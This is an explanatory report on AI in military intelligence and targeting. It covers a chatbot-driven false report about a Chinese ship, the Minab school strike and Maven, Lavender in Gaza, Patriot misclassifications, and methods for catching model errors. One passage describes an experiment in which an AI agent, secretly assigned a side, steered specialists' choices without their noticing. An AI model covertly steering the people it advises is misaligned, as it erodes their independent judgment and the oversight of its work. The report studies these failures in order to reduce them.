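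People also change claims when they pass them on, as the press coverage of the ship shows. CNN described components of a nuclear weapons program, which might be ordinary-looking machine parts. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* refers to nuclear materials, which suggests uranium or plutonium. TechRadar's headline includes the phrase "nuclear arms on board". A commander would respond very differently to machine parts than to a finished warhead.

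A single number can also hide doubt. *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (Yarhi-Milo, 2026) warns that AI may present leaders' own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis". According to HeadTopics' summary of the commentary, Yarhi-Milo recalls the night in May 2011 when President Obama's advisers, using largely the same data, reached different estimates of the likelihood that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. She imagines an AI system that merges their views into a probability of 63.7%.

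An average leaves out how much the advisers disagree. If five advisers give 40, 55, 60, 70 and 95%, their average is 64%, the same as if all five had said 64%. But a president would have more reason in the first case to ask what the most confident adviser knows and why the most doubtful one disagrees. The decimal place in 63.7% also makes the estimate look more precise than any of the advisers claimed.

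### A format that suggests someone has checked

Ynetnews notes that the analyst's report looked like the documents military decision-makers are used to trusting. That trust may once have been reasonable, because writing a formal report took effort and analysts had little reason to put that effort into weak claims.

Suppose an office considers 200 claims a month, half of them well founded. When a report takes half a day to write, the analysts write up 90 of the well-founded claims and 20 of the weak ones, so a reader can expect 82% of the reports (90 of 110) to be well founded. Now suppose AI cuts the work to a few minutes and the analysts write up 90 claims of each kind. Only half of the reports are well founded, but they look the same as before. A reader who still expects 82% will trust them too much.

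The office could avoid this by keeping its old standard for what deserves a report. But several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that the technology increases the pressure on analysts to produce and distribute intelligence quickly. They also thought that younger analysts, who are used to such tools, may trust them more readily. One source said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". These are opinions, though an inspector could check the source's claim that the ship episode was more than an isolated case by counting similar cases.

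### Readers who cannot see how a text came about

The officials who stopped the operation learned of the chatbot's role only when they examined the report. Asking the analyst earlier how she reached her conclusion might not reveal that role, because she could answer honestly without mentioning the chatbot.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) tested this with 50 specialists in estimating cause and effect from data. Each specialist analysed a dataset with an AI agent that could write code, chose between two defensible methods at four points, and then recommended whether to continue a policy. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the participants did not know it had been told to take a side.

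Participants chose the agent's preferred method 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, they recalled most of their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When explaining their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, so a commander reading the explanations would usually have seen no sign of AI.

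The experiment does not measure how often experts accept false claims, because both options were always defensible. The agent's preference for a particular final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The agent probably had more influence through the earlier choices. Its assigned preferences for those choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This last analysis was exploratory and needs to be replicated.

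### One claim counted as several

Once a report circulates, other offices may cite it. A reader who sees the same claim in three reports may take it as confirmed, even though all three rely on one chatbot answer. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting.

An officer who counts repetitions of a claim as independent evidence can greatly overestimate its probability. Suppose the odds that a ship is carrying weapons components are 1 to 999 and, under the odds rule, a report of this quality multiplies them by 9. One report raises the probability from 0.1% to about 0.9%. If two other offices repeat the claim and the officer treats all three reports as independent, he multiplies the odds by 9 × 9 × 9, or 729. His estimate rises to 42%, although he has no more evidence than he had after the first report.

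Chatbots that search government databases could make such loops faster. If an office stores a false report in a database, a second analyst's chatbot may retrieve it and cite it as a source. Once the second report is also stored, a third chatbot finds two documents that agree. To undo the mistake, the office would have to correct every later report that used the claim, including those that paraphrased it without naming the source. Nothing in the published accounts indicates that the ship report was repeated in this way.

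Multiple news articles about the ship provide about as much evidence that the episode happened as one article would. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* and the other retellings all depend on CNN's sources. The Daily Beast added an official statement but no second witness.

### What three reviewers remove

Reviewers can stop a false report before it circulates, but adding more of them helps only if they don't all miss the same errors. Suppose that 5% of draft reports contain a serious error, and that each reviewer catches 80% of the errors she sees. If three reviewers check independently, the share of reports with an error that gets past all of them is

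5% × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04%

If the second and third reviewers rely on the first one's approval, they catch nothing that she missed, even though the report carries three signatures. The share is then 5% × 0.2, or 1%, which is 25 times as high as when all three review independently.

Reviewers can also miss the same errors without speaking to each other, because some errors are harder to see. Suppose 500 of 10,000 reports contain an error. Of these errors, 400 are easy to spot, such as an impossible date, and each reviewer catches 95% of them. The other 100 are hard, such as a fluent but false description of a cargo, and each reviewer catches only 20%. On average, a reviewer catches 80% of all errors. The table shows how many remain.

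| How the reviewers work | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, all errors equally hard | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| Independent, some errors harder | 100 | 65 | 51 |
| Later reviewers rely on the first | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the middle row, 51 errors remain, nearly all of them hard ones. An office that measured each reviewer's average success rate and multiplied the results would expect only 4 errors.

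The Defense Department official told the Daily Beast that the military analyses "hundreds of potential threats" each day. If the military wrote 300 reports a day and the hypothetical 5% applied, fully independent review would let through about one faulty report every eight days. Review would let through about three every two days with the harder errors, and three every day if the later reviewers relied on the first.

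The number of errors reviewers catch also depends on what they examine. A reviewer who reads only the finished text might catch 20% of false cargo descriptions, while one who opens the manifest might catch 80%. At those rates, three independent readers of the text would miss about 51% of the errors, and a single reviewer with the manifest would miss 20%. In the ship episode, officials found the error by examining the intelligence behind the report.

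### Agencies that use the same model

Commanders often look for confirmation from a second agency. Yarhi-Milo argues that such confirmation may become less useful, because the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the military services will probably all rely on the same models and overlapping data. According to HeadTopics, she calls the result "synthetic consensus", in which several assessments appear independent but agree partly because the agencies share models and data.

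Agencies do not all use the same tools, but tools with different names can run on the same model. CNN's sources described adoption as decentralised, with different parts of the government using different systems under different rules. The Pentagon also has several suppliers. Engadget lists a reported deal for SpaceXAI's Grok in February 2026 and agreements with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon in May. However, Hindustan Times quotes a former senior official telling CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If two agencies have put their own interfaces on the same commercial model, a commander who sees two product names will overestimate how independent the tools are.

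Different models can make the same mistakes. Pravda.ru's *AI Consensus Fails Medical Fact-Checking* describes a study from the Higher School of Economics in Saint Petersburg in which ten language models classified 108 medical claims as true, false or disputed. Three strong models agreed on 90 claims, but their shared verdict matched that of medical experts only 67.6% of the time, which was no better than one consistent model.

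A rough calculation shows that the models' errors were far from independent. If three models were each right on two thirds of the claims and their errors were unrelated, all three would be right on (2/3)³, or 30%, of the claims. Even if models that erred on a claim always chose the same wrong option, all three would agree on a wrong answer for only (1/3)³, or 4%. They would then agree on about 36 of the 108 claims, and 89% of those shared verdicts would be right. The real models agreed two and a half times as often, and their shared verdicts were right much less often.

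Much of this agreement came from the models labeling nearly 60% of the claims "disputed". The experts gave that label to 26%. For example, the experts classed the claim that rosehip tea raises blood sugar as false, but the models called it disputed because people might add sugar or honey. When the models answered "true" or "false", they were right 87 to 96% of the time, so a shared definite answer may deserve more trust than the overall figure suggests. These results are second-hand and concern medical claims. They support the general worry about shared errors but don't show how often such errors occur in intelligence reports.

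When two agencies use the same model, agreement between their reports is evidence against some kinds of error but not others. A model's guesses about an arbitrary fact vary, as DeepSeek-V3's did in the birthday test, so if both agencies ask for such a fact and the model is guessing, their answers will often differ. Comparing the reports won't reveal a systematic error, however. If a model has learned to associate a certain type of pump with uranium enrichment, it will probably make that connection for both agencies, and the two reports will match.

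Using different documents can keep two agencies from making the same error, even when they use the same model. Suppose one agency's chatbot has only the manifest, while another's has photographs of the crates being loaded but not the manifest. If the manifest contains a misleading entry, the second chatbot could still identify the cargo correctly. Two different models that both process the manifest could both misidentify it. A commander comparing two assessments therefore needs to know which documents each agency used, as well as which model.

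## False positives in targeting: Minab, Gaza and the Patriot batteries

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, with two Tomahawk cruise missiles. Nobody caught the error that led to the attack in time, unlike the one about the Chinese ship, which officials found before anyone boarded it. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children.

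Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, but later counts are lower. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) lists 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Drop Site News reporters counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). United Nations investigators counted 157, including 123 children, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026).

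### Minab: a record that nobody corrected

American intelligence had classified the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. That had once been reasonable, since the land belonged to a Guard compound and officials told The New York Times (2026) that the building had not always been a school. The classification stayed the same after the building became one.

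- **2013:** Satellite images show the school and the base inside one compound.
- **2016:** Images show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.
- **2018:** An image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.
- **2019:** An American analyst notices the changes and records them in a system that has no connection to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting.
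- **February 2026:** The site enters Maven as a potential target, still classified as a Guard facility.

The UN's experts concluded that the school building was the intended target, which rules out a stray missile. Maven's accuracy at recognising objects in images has little bearing on the case, since no published account describes a detector that mistook the school for something else. The false positive was already in the database. It stayed there because of a false negative, when the analyst's correct observation failed to reach the people who chose targets.

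The site's location also made it plausible as a target. The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Guard, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), so a reviewer who knew the area would have expected to see military buildings there.

### A few days for more than a thousand targets

Most of what the public knows about the checks comes from officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry and spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. They described many small failures rather than a single disastrous decision. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to The New Indian Express, the collapse of negotiations with Iran left planners only days to assess and approve that many sites. Staff used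 to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but with Maven they did much of this work in several minutes.

The New Arab, citing CNN, reports that analysts could not update all the records before the strikes began. A rough calculation suggests that a simple check of each site was still possible. If an analyst needs ten minutes to compare a target's record with a recent satellite image, checking 1,000 targets takes 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour days for one person and two days for ten people. Checks would have taken longer where an image left the analyst unsure about a site, but presumably this would not have happened for most sites on such a list.

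The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had helped draw up no-strike lists and verify that targets were military (Michigan Public, 2026). Defense Secretary Hegseth cut these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command, which carried out the attack, shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from the teams reviewed the Minab site. Officials blamed this on the cuts and on a decision to keep the group out of planning, so more staff alone might not have led to a review. Such reviews had become routine but were never compulsory, and it is uncertain whether one would have exposed the error.

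The Biden administration had expanded these teams after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. A Defense Department review blamed that strike on poor intelligence and rushed decisions, according to *DoD Says Botched Afghanistan Airstrike in Final Days of War Was Due* (2021). The officials cited the same two causes for Minab.

Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review proposed targets, and The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high at every stage of the review. According to Focus.ua's *Провал розвідки і технологій*, a Pentagon official involved in the inquiry said that they had been confident in their intelligence and that Minab showed the danger of being too confident. In the language of Directive 203, the reviewers' high analytic confidence was not justified, because part of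 the evidence was about ten years out of date. If they all relied on the same record, their agreement added almost no evidence beyond that record.

### The dispute over AI's part in Minab

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some staff at Central Command had relied too much on Maven's AI, and that some had expected the software to flag old or inconsistent information about a target. It is unclear why they expected this.

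A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for detecting flaws in it, and that nothing pointed to a fault in its software. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data's quality. They added that users of tools such as Maven often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract.

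Palantir's statement and the officials' account can both be true. The software may have worked as the contract required and still have contributed to the strike, because people who thought it was checking the age of the records had less reason to check the dates themselves. This would be the kind of omission error that Skitka and her colleagues measured in their flight simulator. The published evidence doesn't establish how many people believed this, or whether any of them handled the Minab target.

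Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blame human error for the strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They say the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that the United States had built up over decades. In their account, human analysts missed the changes in satellite images or failed to add public information about the school to the database, though even Iranian business listings included the school. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can process far more information than people can.

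Albergotti's sources are more convincing about where the error began than about what AI would have done. Bloomberg's later account also traces the error to the old record, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post report, had described a probable intelligence error on the target list. But a model can find a business listing only if someone has it search for one, and the sources described usual practice more than the handling of this target. Reviewers would normally look at a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and could send anything odd to software that compares old and new images. Nobody has established whether they requested such a comparison for Minab.

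No published evidence shows that a model chose the school. Maven's recommended targets for the first day included the site, and The Decoder repeats a claim that Anthropic's Claude, as part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. However, people had already labelled the site a military facility before it went into Maven, so software that ranked it highly would have been acting on that label. The ranking may still have mattered, because a site further down the list might have avoided the first day's strikes, when the rush was worst. Without the inquiry's report, it is impossible to tell whether a model affected the site's rank.

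After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for inconsistencies or reasons to remove it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the account includes neither the number of targets examined nor the share of bad ones the tool missed. The tool could have found the analyst's 2019 note only if it had access to the system that held it. If staff assume that an unflagged target is safe to strike, the tool could also strengthen the expectation that caused trouble before Minab.

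The Pentagon has not publicly answered these questions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, linked the impact to an American strike in testimony to Congress in May. In October, sources told Bloomberg that officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing, although other officials had described it as all but complete for months. ABC Color reports that the Pentagon had still not released its conclusions by late November. The UN's experts found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime and that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The US government rejected their findings.

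### Gaza: a list of probable militants

According to Israeli intelligence officers, the army used a model in Gaza to decide who or what counted as military, a classification that came from an old record in Minab. Yuval Abraham described the system in *'Lavender'*, which +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli news sites, published in April 2024. His six sources were officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

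By their account, Lavender scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned the characteristics of known militants and looked for the same characteristics in other people. Changing phones or addresses often, or being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, could raise a person's score. In the first weeks of the war, the system marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

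The claimed error rate of 10% comes from a check early in the war. Intelligence staff examined a sample of several hundred marked people and judged that about 90% of them belonged to the armed groups. The army then approved wide use of the list. If this precision of 90% applied to all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 of them were not militants. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone would give a plausible range of about 2,600 to 5,200 non-militants.

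Gaza has about 2.3 million people, so 3,700 errors imply a false-positive rate of only 0.16%, close to the 0.18% of the NSA's early courier model. The NSA model's precision was probably far lower, because couriers were extremely rare among Pakistan's phone users, while tens of thousands of people in Gaza belonged to armed groups.

The 10% figure also depends on who counts as a militant. One source said the training data included civil defence workers because developers used "Hamas operative" loosely. The system wrongly marked police officers and civil defence workers who communicated much as militants did, as well as relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they will have counted some civilians as correct hits. Commanders also changed the length of the list by moving the threshold, and a lower threshold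 would normally mean lower precision than in the sample.

According to one source, officers spent about 20 seconds on each marked person before approving a strike, and used the time mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The armed groups had no women in such roles, so this check could catch a wrongly marked woman, but not a policeman or a militant's brother. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. At ten minutes each, the same work would take more than two years of eight-hour days, with no days off.

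Even when a label was correct, a strike could kill people nearby. The sources said that the army often bombed suspected junior militants in their homes, and that during the first weeks it accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each one. The list's precision is therefore a poor guide to what share of the dead were civilians.

The Israeli military denied the central claim in a statement that The Guardian published in April 2024, saying that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people forces could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

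Later reporting has made the denial harder to accept fully. The Guardian's *IDF colonel discusses ‘data science magic powder’ for locating terrorists* (2024) describes a February 2023 talk by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200. He said that during the fighting in Gaza in 2021, his team had started from known members of a group and used machine learning to rank other people by how closely they resembled those members. This establishes that the unit had used the technique before the war, but it does not confirm the 37,000 names, the 20 seconds or the 10%.

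The Washington Post's *Israel built an ‘AI factory’ for war* (December 2024) added that the army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction by Lavender, and lowered this to one at the start of the war. Even the looser rule demands more than a check of the target's sex, so practice may have varied between units, or hurried officers may not have followed the rule. The officers' accounts are consistent enough that heavy use of a scoring model is likely. The error rate is an unpublished internal estimate that no outsider has been able to test.

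### Patriot: aircraft classified as missiles

The Patriot batteries used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had far less time. Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire interceptors at them. Its software applied rules that engineers had written, whereas Lavender reportedly learned from examples, but both assigned a label to each case. Patriots shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

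The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 board of inquiry report, the Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

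The board found several causes. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because engineers had based them on many such missiles worldwide and had not adapted them to Iraq's. The crew's training had focused on recognising threats and covered little about spotting false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked full information about nearby air traffic. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, though the board could not prove why. The board also thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing.

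Waiting was a harder choice for the crew than it looks in hindsight. A crew that holds its fire against a real anti-radiation missile may die, so it can justify firing at a much lower probability that the target is correctly identified than planners should accept before striking a building. But such missiles normally come from aircraft, and Iraq's air force was not flying. That should have made the crew doubt the classification, which their screen displayed without this context.

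Patriot software classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the Army had responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping launchers on standby, so that a person had to act before they could fire. On 2 April, an officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to readiness against what seemed to be an incoming missile. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The people involved did not realise that readying the launchers was the last human step before firing.

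In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the system engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas it defended, and probably destroyed them all. It criticised the transponder system's poor performance, the weak links between air-defence units, and a largely automatic way of operating in which crews learned to trust the software. Designers had intended that approach for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were few missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 for each missile.

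At that ratio, even a small false-positive rate is dangerous. If the software caught every missile and misclassified one flight in 1,000, it would raise about four false alarms for each correct one, a precision of about 20%. At one misclassification in 10,000 flights, precision would still be about 71%. The task force noted that some 60 batteries had made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even very unlikely failures could be expected.

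### Different errors need different checks

In all three cases, people approved the attack or were in a position to stop it, but they could catch the error only if they had information that showed it.

| Case | Where the error lay | A check that would repeat it | A check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab | The site's record in a database | Another review of the same record | A recent image or an internet search |
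| Gaza, as the officers describe it | A label based on resemblance to militants | Confirming that the person is a man | Separate evidence of what this person does |
| Patriot | The classification of a radar track | Another look at the same symbol on the screen | A transponder reply, another unit's radar or a longer track |

A measure that reduces one kind of error may not reduce another. With a higher threshold, Lavender would have produced fewer false positives but missed more militants. A higher threshold would not have helped in Minab if, as the accounts suggest, the classification was a database entry with no probability attached. A date on that entry would have been more useful to reviewers. For the Patriot crews, narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles might have prevented the first loss, but aircraft move too fast for any record, however recent, to replace a working transponder.

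More time would also have had a different effect in each case. A few more seconds might have saved the Tornado even if the Patriot crew had done nothing, because the aircraft's movement would have corrected the label. In Minab, another week would not have corrected the record unless somebody had used it to consult a different source. In Gaza, extra minutes per name would have helped only if the officers had other intelligence on that person to examine.

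The cases differed most in how risky it was to take that time. The Patriot crew believed that a missile would hit them within about a minute. A suspected militant can leave his house, though an army that can track him may find him again. The building in Minab could not move. Planners had reason to want a surprise attack on the Guard's navy, but the deadline for approving this site came from their own schedule, and they could have removed one doubtful building from a list of more than 1,000 targets without giving up the attack.

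## Measures that catch errors when time is short

The planners of the Minab strike could have dropped one doubtful building from their list, but only if they had known which one was doubtful. Some measures use software to find doubtful items, which takes mostly computing time. Others change how analysts work and take minutes that analysts may not have.

### Withholding uncertain answers

A model that abstains gives no answer when its confidence is too low. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when rejecting a case is better than risking an error. In the simplest version, the model answers every question, and a separate program gives each answer a confidence score and withholds any below a threshold.

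Researchers judge such a system by the share of questions it answers (coverage) and the error rate among those answers (risk). Plotting risk against coverage at different thresholds gives a curve. The table shows five points on the curve for a hypothetical model that can correctly answer 80 of 100 questions about intercepted messages.

| Share answered | Wrong answers | Error rate | Utility if answers should be 90% reliable |
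|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20% | −0.10 |
| 80% | 10 | 12.5% | −0.02 |
| 60% | 4 | 6.7% | 0.02 |
| 40% | 1 | 2.5% | 0.03 |
| 20% | 1 | 5% | 0.01 |

The last column uses a formula from *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), in which t is the required reliability:

utility = coverage × (1 − error rate − t)

This is the t/(1 − t) grading rule on a different scale. A system that never answers has a utility of zero, which is better here than answering all 100 questions. The best of the five settings answers 40 questions and leaves 60 to the analysts. At six minutes each, the analysts need six hours for those 60, and the model had the right answer to 41 of them. In the last row, the error rate rises again because the one remaining error is among the model's most confident answers. Raising the threshold further would remove that error only after removing most of the correct answers.

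How far the curve falls depends on the confidence score. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had small models check their own answers and used the result as the score. On a set of science questions, Qwen-7B's error rate at 80% coverage was 27.1% with this score, compared with 36.9% with a score based on the average probability of the words in its answer. The share of questions it could answer with an error rate of 10% rose from 0.9 to 46.3%. On TruthfulQA, the collection designed to draw false answers, self-checking lowered the error rate at 80% coverage only from 44.4 to 39.5%, while another score based on word probabilities lowered it to 37.5%. A service would therefore have to test a score on the kind of questions it handles before relying on it.

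Developers can also train a model to abstain by itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, show why the usual figures make such models hard to compare. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first answers only 0.05% of all questions wrongly, compared with 8% for the second, but the second gives far more correct answers. These figures are not enough to tell which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

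Zhang and colleagues compared methods when each answered the same share of questions, using three open models and three sets of factual questions. One method was TruthRL, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones. On average, 84% of the questions that TruthRL's models declined were ones the original model had got wrong. A separate program that withheld some of the original model's answers did about as well (85%) when it measured how much the model's answers to the same question disagreed, but reached only 59% when it used word probabilities. TruthRL's remaining advantage was that its models gave better answers.

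The researchers then trained models only for accuracy and used a separate program to decide when to abstain. The average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, though TruthRL did better in 10 of 27 comparisons. For an intelligence service in a crisis, the more important difference is that an operator can immediately change the separate program's threshold for abstaining. TruthRL's coverage hardly changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining.

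An operator can also choose the threshold to meet an error limit. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) counts errors on test questions with known answers and allows for the chance that the sample contains unusually few errors. If 6 of 300 accepted answers are wrong, the measured error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.9%. That threshold would meet a 5% limit but not a 3% limit.

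None of these methods helps if the screen hides the withheld cases, since analysts may then read silence as an all-clear.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction methods use cases with known answers to set a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. One version deletes doubtful claims from a model's answer instead of withholding the whole answer. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on answers that models write from supplied documents. The method works in five steps.

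1. Collect n calibration questions like those the system will face, and have the model answer them.
2. Split each answer into single claims, and have a program score how well the documents support each claim.
3. Find out which claims are false, and note the highest score of any false claim in each answer. Keeping only claims above that score would have removed every falsehood from that answer.
4. Choose an acceptable failure rate, α (alpha). Sort the n noted scores from lowest to highest, and use the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
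5. In new answers, delete every claim that does not score above the threshold.

The guarantee is that all remaining claims in a new answer will be true with a probability of at least 1 − α.

Suppose a service has nine calibration questions, and the highest-scoring false claim in each answer scored 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.35, 0.41, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.90. The service accepts a failure rate of 20%. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.62. A model then writes a new summary of the reports on the depot.

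| Claim | Score | Threshold 0.62 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine army trucks are at the depot. | 0.95 | Keep | Keep |
| An officer ordered the depot to be ready by Friday. | 0.81 | Keep | Delete |
| The trucks collected the crates. | 0.48 | Delete | Delete |

If the new question resembles the other nine, the guarantee holds because its answer's highest-scoring false claim is equally likely to take any of the ten positions in the combined ranking. In eight of those positions, the claim's score is no higher than the threshold, so the filter removes every false claim in the answer.

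For a failure rate of 10%, the threshold rises to 0.90 and the filter deletes the officer's order, so lowering the risk of a false positive has produced a false negative. For a failure rate of 5%, the formula requires a tenth score, but there are only nine, so the filter has to delete everything. A service needs at least 19 calibration questions to promise a 5% failure rate and still keep any text.

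An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. Chen and colleagues found that strict settings often left answers empty or uninformative. They propose reporting how many answers still contain at least one claim, and how many contain enough correct information to answer the question.

The other main weakness is distribution shift. Suppose the service moves its filter from army depots to naval traffic, where half of the answers contain a false claim that scores above 0.62. Half of the filtered answers will then contain a falsehood, although the calculated guarantee is still 80%. Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee failed under such shifts and when misleading material appeared among the documents, both of which can occur in a crisis.

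The filter is fast. Small programs that judge whether one text supports another scored claims at least as well as language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. Calibrating the filter is slow because people have to establish which claims are true. At two minutes per claim, checking 100 answers with ten claims each would take 33 hours, so an intelligence service would have to do most of this work before a crisis and repeat it when conditions change.

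*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise concludes that a shift requires recalibration. It adds that the method is no longer justified if the search for documents fails, and that a higher threshold cannot make up for an unreliable scoring program. Chen's team had assumed that the system already had the documents needed to answer each question. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) apply conformal prediction to the search itself, keeping only passages that probably come from the right source. A second program then estimates whether the answer is consistent with those passages.

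### Agreement among repeated answers

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal a guess, as it did with Adam Kalai's birthday. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Farquhar and colleagues developed in papers of 2023 and 2024, turns the disagreement into a number. A program groups answers that have the same meaning, so that "Friday" and "it will arrive on Friday" count as one answer. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is

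H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₖ ln pₖ)

Suppose an operator asks a model ten times when a delivery is due. If it answers Friday every time, the entropy of its answers, H, is 0. If it answers Friday five times, Saturday three times and Monday twice, H is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32, or 1.03. Ten different answers would give 2.30. The operator can withhold the model's answer when H is above a chosen limit.

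A paragraph may contain one guess among many sound statements, so later work applies the method to individual claims. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) generates 25 more answers to the same prompt and sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. A claim that 24 answers support has an entropy of 0.17, while an even split between support and contradiction gives 0.69.

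Generating 25 answers takes 25 times the computation of one, but with enough hardware they can run in parallel, so the wait may hardly grow. The method needs no documents and takes no time from analysts. Zhang and colleagues measured 85% for this method and 59% for word probabilities, which is good evidence that it finds errors in short factual answers.

Comparing a model's repeated answers to the same question misses errors that the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that keeps the same meaning across the model's standard answer and 15 random repeats. The entropy of these answers is zero, as it is for a fact the model knows well. More repeats help little. If a model gives the same wrong answer 99% of the time, there is an 86% chance that all 15 repeats will give it.

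Repeated answers also draw on the same documents, so low entropy is weak evidence that a claim based on a single document is true. A small program can instead learn to recognise likely errors from the model's internal activity, but it needs examples with known answers. Zhang and colleagues used such a program in their system and had to refit it after training the model for accuracy.

### Checking claims against their sources

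Comparing a text with its sources can expose a consistent error if the sources contradict it. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) describes an automated version of this check for long reports with citations. A model extracts the claims, pairs each with the source it cites, and grades the support as full (1), partial (0) or absent (−1). If a claim cites several sources, the model grades each one separately.

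*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) checked claims in financial reports written by AI research tools against their citations, and about 10 to 20% could not be verified. One report said a British investigation of Amazon ended in February 2024, but the government page it cited gave 3 November. Another made a correct claim about a company takeover but cited a web page that had never existed. A failed check is therefore a reason to look further, since the claim may still be true.

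A working link is also weak evidence that a claim is accurate. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that they consistently linked to real, relevant pages, but that the cited claims were much less reliably accurate. Accuracy fell when the models searched more widely, while the links looked as good as before. A hurried reader who only checks that a link opens a page on the right topic would miss these errors.

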